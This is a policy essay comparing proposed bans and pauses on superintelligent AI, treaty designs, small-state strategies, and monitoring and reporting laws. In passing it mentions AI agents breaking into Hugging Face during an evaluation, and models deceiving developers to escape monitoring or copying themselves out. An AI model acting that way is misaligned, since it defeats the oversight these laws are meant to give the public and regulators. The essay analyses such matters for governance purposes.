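The American bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems.

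Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations), so unlike the ban, it would affect today's models. By outside estimates, GPT-4 already exceeded that threshold in 2023, so the pause would be about as broad as the one the open letter asked for that year. The pause would end once the department had its rules and reviews in place, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban. Given these differences, a politician could sensibly support either measure without the other.

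Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. In November it was still in committee in both houses. Democrats take control in January, but Trump could veto the bill.

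The bill is a national statute, which binds people and companies working in one country. A treaty binds states, each of which then needs its own statute to make its companies comply. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked British ministers both to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

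An American statute would stop most of the leading developers even without a treaty. A British one would mainly affect Google DeepMind, so its supporters value it largely for its effect on other countries. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. The American bill would also direct the government to use agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

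### ControlAI's design

ControlAI, the group behind the British and Canadian campaigns, has published the text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which it drafted with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It is a British statute, but clause 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty and lists what the treaty should contain:

1. All members prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence.
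2. They monitor and restrict its "precursors", the things a developer would need or achieve on the way to it.
3. They set up verification, inspection and enforcement that give "a reasonable degree of assurance" of compliance.
4. Other states can join later.
5. Members can take measures, together or alone, to induce the remaining states to join.

This is only an outline of a treaty. The rest of the bill shows in much more detail how one member would apply the treaty at home.

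ControlAI defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. The ban covers any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising, displacing or bypassing the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids the argument about what intelligence is. But officials could be certain that a system met it only after the system had overcome one of these institutions, so the law has to take effect much earlier.

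The precursors serve this purpose. They include computing power and certain skills, if a model can use them without real human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately working to improve one of these skills by a meaningful amount would count as facilitating superintelligence. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems, would be a crime in itself.

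The ban would therefore restrict models far short of superintelligence. In London, the kind of research that AI already leads at Anthropic would be legal only if a person had specified or approved the AI's aims and methods before each main stage. This limits recursive self-improvement more tightly than Amodei's waiting period, and it targets the activity that worries AISI most. The rule on hacking is harder to justify because it makes no exception for good intentions. A company would break it by improving an autonomous model to help hospitals find security holes in their own software.

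Inspection starts with data centres and cloud companies. Those that the Home Secretary designates must record who uses their computing power, how much, and, if they know, for what purpose. Inspectors can enter business premises, operate a company's models to test them, and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the results. That last power is well designed, because a developer that hasn't seen a test can't train a model to pass it.

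It is much less clear who would carry out inspections under the treaty. Clause 32 doesn't name an international inspectorate or say whether Chinese experts could enter a British data centre. ControlAI calls the domestic visits it proposes "challenge inspections", the term used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so a treaty can include a strong inspection power that governments are too cautious to use.

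Under the outline's domestic penalties, an individual who developed a superintelligence or did automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the developer hadn't broken the law. This stop power is broader than the shutdown power ministers rejected on 11 September. The outline has no comparable penalty for a state that breaks the treaty.

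Neither the bill nor the outline specifies when the ban would end, so Parliament would have to repeal the law to lift it. The 2025 statement, which Browne had signed, included conditions for lifting a ban, but ControlAI left them out. A fixed test might encourage developers to claim they had passed it. Still, a government that joined would want to know what would release it from the ban, and China might reasonably suspect that a ban with no end was meant to preserve the American lead.

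### The campaigns in Westminster and Ottawa

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, announced the British bill in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He had called for such a law in LabourList the year before. In his PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he accepts that the bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself but expects it to "compel the government to reckon with the threats". He introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

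*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day that the government would not support Sobel's bill, though it was considering narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, its first proper debate, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described an upcoming debate, to be led by the Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on the subject. Sobel's bill had presumably run out of time, as most such bills do.

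Sobel says he belongs to a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign. That number overstates support for a ban. They signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which warns about superintelligence but calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had already promised in its manifesto. The signatories also include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster.

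A letter to Burnham dated 11 September is better evidence. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, asked him to back Sobel's bill and pursue a treaty through the G20 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They are about one in twenty members of the two houses. Burnham has since taken up the G20 but not the ban.

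The Commons business committee may do more to change British law. In November it called for a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants an international convention. Its plan doesn't ban anything in advance, so ministers could accept it without first deciding what superintelligence is. If a treaty came later, the regulator could enforce it.

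The Canadian statement goes further than the British one by asking the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence. The phrase was Ronald Reagan's slogan in his arms talks with the Soviet Union, and it means that no state should have to take another's word. ControlAI treats the danger as a matter of national security wherever the system is built. The MPs and senators who signed the statement therefore endorsed a prohibition, which most of the British 125 have not done. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are among the experts who endorsed the statement. It doesn't explain how Canada would check whether a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia was complying with the ban.

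### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent than the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties that advocates like to cite, because it restricted a profitable civilian industry. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Two dozen countries signed at first, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out. They signed before the science was settled, since the measurements that firmly tied CFCs to the ozone hole over Antarctica came in around the time of the signing and afterwards. This is a useful answer to governments that want to wait for more evidence about AI.

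Only a few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. AI's supply chain is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.

The parallel is weaker for substitutes. DuPont and its competitors accepted a phase-out much more easily because they expected to sell replacement chemicals, and customers didn't care which chemical cooled their refrigerators. Sobel and Hunt propose specialised AI, such as tools for medicine or energy, as the equivalent substitute for superintelligence. Many customers might be content with that. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money on the promise of far more capable systems, and no substitute would give a government the military advantage it hopes to get from such systems.

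Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that refused to join risked losing its customers and its supplies. Members of an AI treaty could similarly withhold chips from countries that refuse to join, which ControlAI's fifth item would allow. This would work against most countries but hardly against the United States, whose companies design the chips. American export controls have so far slowed China without persuading it to stop.

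Money also helped the Montreal Protocol gain members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the rich members had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could offer states that gave up the race to superintelligence a share in the benefits of safer systems, but ControlAI's outline includes no such offer.

The most important difference is that the American government pushed for the Montreal Protocol in the 1980s, while Trump rejects even international guardrails on AI. The government had calculated that the skin cancers avoided were worth far more than the cost, and the Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0. The United States had also banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so its companies had a reason to want foreign rivals under similar rules. This supports ControlAI's plan to start with a domestic ban, but the country that goes first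 has to be one that hosts the producers. A British ban would give Google DeepMind some reason to want its foreign rivals regulated, but an American ban would give nearly the whole industry that reason.

CFCs are also easy to detect because they end up in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The ozone treaty could therefore rely partly on air measurements, but these can't detect a secret training run, so an AI treaty would need inspectors.

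### The main objections

Cheating is a more serious problem for this treaty than for most. Hunt admits that the weapons treaties are imperfect but says they have made the world safer, and he is right that a ban on chemical weapons is worth having even though Syria used them after joining. But if one superintelligence could end human control, a treaty that stopped all but one developer might fail completely. Advocates can reply that a cheat would need thousands of scarce chips, and that even a leaky treaty would deprive the cheat of open research, investment and most of the world's talent. Browne would add that a cheat who built superintelligence would lose control along with everyone else. This should deter a government that believes it, but perhaps not one that thinks its own scientists could keep control where others would fail.

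Opponents also worry that a ban would concentrate power. ControlAI's draft would let one minister see who is using large amounts of computing power, halt their work, and extend the controls to new resources through regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. But inspectors couldn't enter private homes, renewing an emergency order would require a statement to Parliament, and the ban would also apply to the government, including the army. Sobel replies that a superintelligence would take power from everyone. That is a good reason to accept some new powers, but it doesn't settle who should hold them internationally, where the United States and China would probably dominate any inspectorate.

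One objection to an agreement is that it would forfeit some of AI's benefits. Hunt says Britain need not sacrifice growth, because the rules would apply only to the most powerful and dangerous models. Sobel thinks a ban would redirect companies toward AI that people actually want. Nobody would have to give up existing tools, which weakens the objection. However, skills are hard to separate in a general-purpose model. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it. Under ControlAI's draft, regulators would have to manage ordinary abilities that could carry over into the dangerous ones. Some useful progress would therefore stop as well, and advocates would do better to admit this and argue that the agreement is worth the loss.

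Thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. A limit of 10^25 operations might block some harmless systems today but allow dangerous ones in three years. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting members tighten its limits with a two-thirds vote that bound everyone. ControlAI's proposal would leave the details to regulations and require the Home Secretary to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months. This should keep the rules current, but experts would still have to judge what counts as a "material" improvement in a dangerous skill, and that standard may be too unclear for researchers who could face life in prison.

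## Two views of what a small state can do

A small state can't force the United States or China to sign a treaty against superintelligence, and it rarely makes anything that the chip industry couldn't buy elsewhere. Some writers conclude that it should take the pace of AI development as given, secure access to the best models, train its people and prepare for harm. Others think small states can still influence the pace through diplomacy, especially if they act together.

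### Securing access and preparing for harm

Jungpil Hahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, tells readers in Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia that the pause debate is "not ours to drive". Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, also thinks a pause is unlikely because competition between the United States and China makes compliance irrational for both. He asks what the pause would be for. Anthropic's June proposal set no conditions for ending one, so nobody knows what alignment research would have to achieve before training could resume. A small state that campaigned for such a pause would be using its diplomats' time to promote an unfinished plan.

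Hahn is less convincing about history. He argues that arms control is a poor model for a halt to AI development because it worked by managing weapons and left physics research alone. But the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere did restrict weapons development, since engineers use tests to find out whether a new design works. The restriction was only partial because all three countries could keep testing underground.

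Hahn would rather the region concentrated on how it uses AI. Policymakers already do research with it, and regulators use it to reason through technical questions. He fears that if they lose the habit of judging for themselves, nobody will be able to run an oversight regime, and he argues that "you cannot pause your way to better human judgment". Hahn doesn't measure this loss of skill, so for now it is only a plausible worry. Still, training officials is one of the few things a small state can do about AI without anyone else's permission, and it would need trained officials even if it did want to drive the debate.

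The gap in spending also favours this view. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts expected capital spending by five American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. Singapore is one of the richest small states, but public funding for its national AI strategy is about a thousandth of that amount. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, puts the funding at a little over S$1 billion (about US$785 million).

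The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from this for middle powers. Since they were never going to win the race to build AI, they can concentrate on adapting it to their governments and economies. They would have to work out which contracts could guarantee access, where in the AI economy they could make themselves hard to replace, and how to support workers if income moves from wages to capital and then abroad. This applies even more to small states, which had less chance of winning.

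How much access a country needs is less clear. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks access to frontier models is the most important thing for middle powers to secure. Both can be right if the best models matter mainly for defence, cybersecurity and research. A small state might then need frontier access for only a few hundred specialists, which would be much easier to negotiate than access for everyone.

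Even that could be hard to keep. In May 2026, Leicht warned in *Threading the Needle*, his newsletter on AI politics, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". A month later the White House barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, states that adopt American or Chinese systems risk service restrictions and unfavourable terms, while states that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily.

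One response is for a country to commit itself fully to American or Chinese AI in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and some security. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, calls this alignment. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. The Emirates gave up on full technological independence, but used their capital, energy and useful location as bargaining power and secured the data centres and access to advanced models.

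Few small states have as much to offer as the Emirates, which, with about 11 million people, are slightly too big to count as one. Norway has plenty of electricity, but a country with neither energy nor capital would have to take whatever terms it could get. Chatham House acknowledges that even a stronger partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, may have to adopt the superpower's rules, and loses the rival's technology. The paper recommends a written agreement on when either side may suspend access. That would be worth having, but a small state would have no practical way to hold Washington to it if there were another order like June's.

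Preparation also works only against some dangers. A government can rehearse how its hospitals would respond to a cyberattack and retrain people who lose their jobs, but it can't rehearse for a superintelligence that nobody controls. If Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction is anywhere near right, a well-prepared Singapore is in almost as much danger as an unprepared one. The case for adaptation is therefore strong on what a small state can do alone, but it gives no reason to think that this will be enough.

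### Convening, certifying and voting together

A small state that nobody sees as a threat can sometimes host talks that rivals couldn't hold in each other's capitals. The RSIS commentary, by the doctoral student Pong Soon Wu, gives examples of small states playing this and other useful roles. Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook that gathers the strategies of members of the Forum of Small States. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre. The Nordic countries support the EU's AI Act but push for rules closer to their own preferences. Hosting infrastructure may also help. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, and the more others depend on these, the more a larger power has to lose by bullying their host.

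These examples show that small states are active and that others take part, but none shows a developer or a superpower doing something it had previously refused to do. RSIS also lists discouraging cases. Lithuania came under pressure from China in a diplomatic row in 2022, and Ireland couldn't block EU rulings on Apple's tax arrangements. Hosting Apple's European headquarters gave Ireland little power over the EU's decisions.

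Small states could also pass a UN General Assembly resolution on superintelligence over American and Chinese objections if they voted together, since the Forum of Small States has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193. The resolution wouldn't bind either country, however. The forum is also an informal group whose members vote as they please, and a member with an Emirati-style deal with Washington would have good reason to abstain.

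Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) that the great powers might need a go-between. Tran starts from the fact that even developers can't fully explain what their models do. The United States and China therefore can't check each other's claims by looking inside a model, and have to rely on procedures such as audits and certificates. Drug regulators have long worked this way, approving medicines on trial evidence without knowing exactly why they work. A country with technical skill and good relations with both sides, which Tran calls a technological swing state, could run such procedures for AI.

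Tran's theory matters for a pause because someone both superpowers trust would have to confirm that training had stopped. A small state might be more acceptable in that role than Britain, a close American ally. However, the superpowers would first have to want an inspector, and the theory is better at explaining who might get the job than why they would create it.

Tran tests the theory on South Korea, Singapore and India, of which only Singapore is a small state. South Korea offers the clearest evidence of influence. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. It had leverage because it makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. Even so, by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. South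 Korea was also seeking to loosen a restriction, whereas supporters of a pause want to impose one.

In Tran's account, Singapore's influence comes from standards. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, is guidance for organisations that use AI, and industry groups have adopted it as a template. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to turn the discussion from precaution and security toward development, which probably made a pause less likely. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and that the paper doesn't offer a full causal theory. The evidence would be more persuasive if Washington and Beijing had both accepted a third country's certificate for a frontier model, but that hasn't happened yet.

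The middle position between the two superpowers may also be getting harder to hold. In the summer of 2026, Kazakhstan, a middle power of about 21 million people, joined both America's Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization within about three weeks. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the State Department has since said countries can't be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. Working with both sides has brought Kazakhstan more AI investment, including a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, but no say over how fast anyone develops frontier models.

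Siyi Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, sees more promise in supply chains. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu wants smaller countries to form compact groups in which each supplies something the others need. Specialised companies in France, Israel, Sweden and the United States already supply the optical parts for advanced AI chips. Liu expects this mutual dependence to deter a superpower from coercing any one member. The evidence so far consists of examples like the optical parts, and the next phase of Liu's project is meant to test the idea.

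One of Liu's own examples shows the danger of using a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others can't easily go around. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. A country that uses a chokepoint may therefore lose it, so the threat works best if the country never has to carry it out.

Sharing expertise carries less risk. Several small states could pay for one team of model testers, agree on common standards for government purchases, and bargain with developers together. Chatham House recommends joint purchasing and common standards partly because a superpower finds it harder to isolate a country that belongs to a group. A shared team could learn as much about a model as a larger country's institute does, if the developer gave it access.

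### A coalition against both superpowers

Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center says in GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that coalitions of middle powers do best on narrow issues where they don't confront the United States or China directly. By contrast, Amadori and co-authors proposed in 2025 that other countries form a coalition to make both superpowers stop developing superintelligence. They don't assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

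Amadori and co-authors argue that middle powers have no safe alternative. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best system also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow, as the group's earlier *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains. The leader might eventually be able to dominate everyone else. A weaker country could ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and then respects its allies' sovereignty. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". Chatham House also describes aligning with a superpower, but the stakes here are much higher.

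The proposed agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. Members accept a system for verifying that nobody is developing superintelligence. They could take it from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt.
2. The agreement takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then they can show their willingness without paying much for it.
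3. Members control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
4. The agreement sets red lines for AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation, and every member imposes them at once, which spreads any retaliation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
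6. As the coalition grows, staying outside costs more. Each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so eventually one does, and the last holdout follows.

The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. India could make up the difference by itself, but it has focused its diplomacy on getting more AI to developing countries. Norway and Singapore together would add less than 0.2% of the world's population. A small state could help start the coalition or host its secretariat, but could do very little to bring the agreement into force.

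The coalition would also have to hold together. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, discusses a milder plan in which the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Norway and others combine their chokepoints to bargain for American AI. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's chipmaking machines and Norway its energy. guywj warns that Washington might pick off the members one by one. It would have even more reason to do so if they were trying to shut down its leading industry. Many of them also rely on the United States for defence. Finland, for example, would hesitate to join an embargo against its most powerful NATO ally. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep wavering members in, but they would also discourage countries from joining.

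These two coalitions would use the same assets for opposite purposes. A country that threatens to withhold chipmaking machines to get better models can't easily make the same threat to stop anyone from building them. Until it makes such a threat, a small state can follow much of the advice from both sides, since trained officials and good relations help with both adaptation and diplomacy. An embargo would force it to choose, because countries that joined would probably lose the access that advocates of adaptation want them to secure.

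Amadori and co-authors concede that timing is a weakness of their proposal. Leaders who believe that superintelligence is close may accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. The authors also expect both superpowers to be able to replace foreign chip suppliers within several years, so the coalition's economic power would shrink just as the danger grew. The coalition's remaining option would be to claim self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and extending it to a training run would be a very large step. It is also hard to see a coalition carrying out a threat of force against a nuclear-armed superpower, and the group itself describes nuclear deterrence of AI development as very shaky.

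*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty for a halt, instead treats the United States and China as essential parties whose interests the deal must accommodate. MIRI accepts that not every country would have to join, as long as the members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition without the United States would control some of the chip factories but much less of the chip design and cloud computing, so Amadori's version has to rely on punishment, whereas MIRI's could restrict the supply of chips and computing.

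Persuasion might require fewer resources than either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing is against a state's interests, and it cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If a superpower could come to see a moratorium as good for itself, smaller states would do better to provide evidence and a meeting place than to impose an embargo, which might make American voters angrier with the coalition than with the developers.

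### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how companies and governments behave, so it can be checked. One question is whether a restriction ends an activity or moves it to another country (displacement). Even *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against developing superintelligence, accepts that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving. For a country with no frontier training to ban, the question is mostly about what it hosts. If Norway refused to power a training cluster, the developer might build less, or it might build the same cluster in Texas a few months later, as the first view assumes.

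A small state's influence also depends on whether foreign companies obey its rules. A developer that dislikes a rule in a country of six million people can follow it everywhere, make a special version for that country, or leave. If following it everywhere is cheapest, the rule spreads without a treaty. This is called the Brussels effect, after EU rules that companies chose to apply worldwide, but the EU is a market of about 450 million people. A developer's choice probably depends on how burdensome the rule is. Sending Singapore a copy of an incident report takes an afternoon, but a developer that delayed a model to comply with Singapore's rules could lose its lead.

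Finally, the two sides disagree about whether larger powers follow when small states act first. Attendance at a conference is weak evidence that they do, and so is a similar policy adopted later, because the larger power may have had its own reasons. The evidence would be much stronger if a large power first resisted a small state's proposal and then changed its position without any other obvious cause. If that happens only with undemanding measures, such as shared test methods, a small state can still pursue them while protecting its own access and skills. It would need much better evidence before risking that access for a coalition that aims to stop both superpowers.

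## What monitoring and reporting commitments require, and whether they could support a pause

Governments that won't pause frontier AI usually offer to monitor it instead. A leading developer in San Francisco must now report to the EU and California, and from January 2027 must also report to New York State. It may also have promised more under the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. A government that wanted a pause would need this kind of information, since officials can't halt a training run they don't know about. But the rules differ in how soon anyone outside the company would learn of a danger, and most of them let the company decide what to do about it.

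The table compares the main monitoring and reporting commitments. The Seoul commitments are promises companies made at or soon after a government summit in South Korea in May 2024.

| | Who reports | What, and to whom | How fast | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer Europeans a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | The existence of the model, its risks and serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for the model; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code of practice | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |
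| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety incidents and risks from internal use, to the state's emergency office; a safety framework, to the public | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal risks roughly every three months | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
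| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, defined much as in California | Safety incidents, to the state; a safety framework, to the public | 72 hours for incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | A safety framework with risk thresholds, to the public | By February 2025 | Nobody | None |
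| Paris Call | The companies that signed | Capabilities and known risks, to the public; serious incidents and warning signs, to governments and other companies | No deadline | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |

### The European Union

The AI Act has the earliest trigger. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve that much computing power well in advance, so they normally know before training starts. Above the threshold, the law presumes a model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

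A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details of the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Signatories must report within two days if their model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

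Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, request the source code, and test a model itself or hire experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can send it alerts. If a test raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The EU can therefore already stop sales of a model in Europe, but it has no comparable power over a data centre in Texas.

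The duties are harder to apply to models that never reach the market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so the duties can apply long before release. However, the Act exempts research and development that comes before a product reaches the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that it owed the AI Office nothing because it had not offered the model to Europeans. The Commission may disagree, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

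### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they would recognise and handle a catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promised to halt training at a stated level of capability and the company carried on, the attorney general could sue. The fine would be trivial for a company of that size, but the publicity might do more damage. The company could also avoid a lawsuit by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

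The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. July's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI might have had a decent argument that it didn't have to report it to California. A law meant to give early warning should probably require developers to report a loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

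California has stronger rules on how developers use their own models internally. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from this use. The state also protects employees who report such dangers.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the closest thing in these state laws to a power to stop developers.

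Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress build a national law on the common core of all three and then override the state laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews that proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She fears that Congress would override the state laws first, which it could do in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

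OpenAI's plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, to test each one before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. As Khan notes, the strength of such a rule depends on how many testers CAISI can hire. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing.

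Khan also finds weaknesses that the state laws partly share. A developer would write its own framework, report on it, and decide which passages to black out as trade secrets. Outside auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the framework was any good or the report complete. She proposes that developers file a full version confidentially with a regulator, which seems simple and hard to object to. Agreeing on definitions may take longer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

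### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. Governments have published different lists of who signed. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway are on all of them. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office left those three out, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also counts six states. The French communiqué names all three as participants, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so Britain attended, but it is unclear whether it signed.

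Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Sakana AI. Four research and civil-society groups also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, as did representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list. Several of the companies that signed are far from the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes AI-generated video presenters. The signatures that matter for a pause are those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

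One clause bears directly on a pause. It commits developers to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can switch off the models they control, including models in training or in use in-house. The Government of the Netherlands' text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. Most of the rules in the table concern information, but this one requires companies to be able to stop. It doesn't set a level of danger at which they must stop, though a government that later ordered a halt would be dealing with companies that had already agreed to build a way to switch their models off.

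The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. That promise would be demanding in a country with such an authority, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Trump's June order disclaimed any power to license models.

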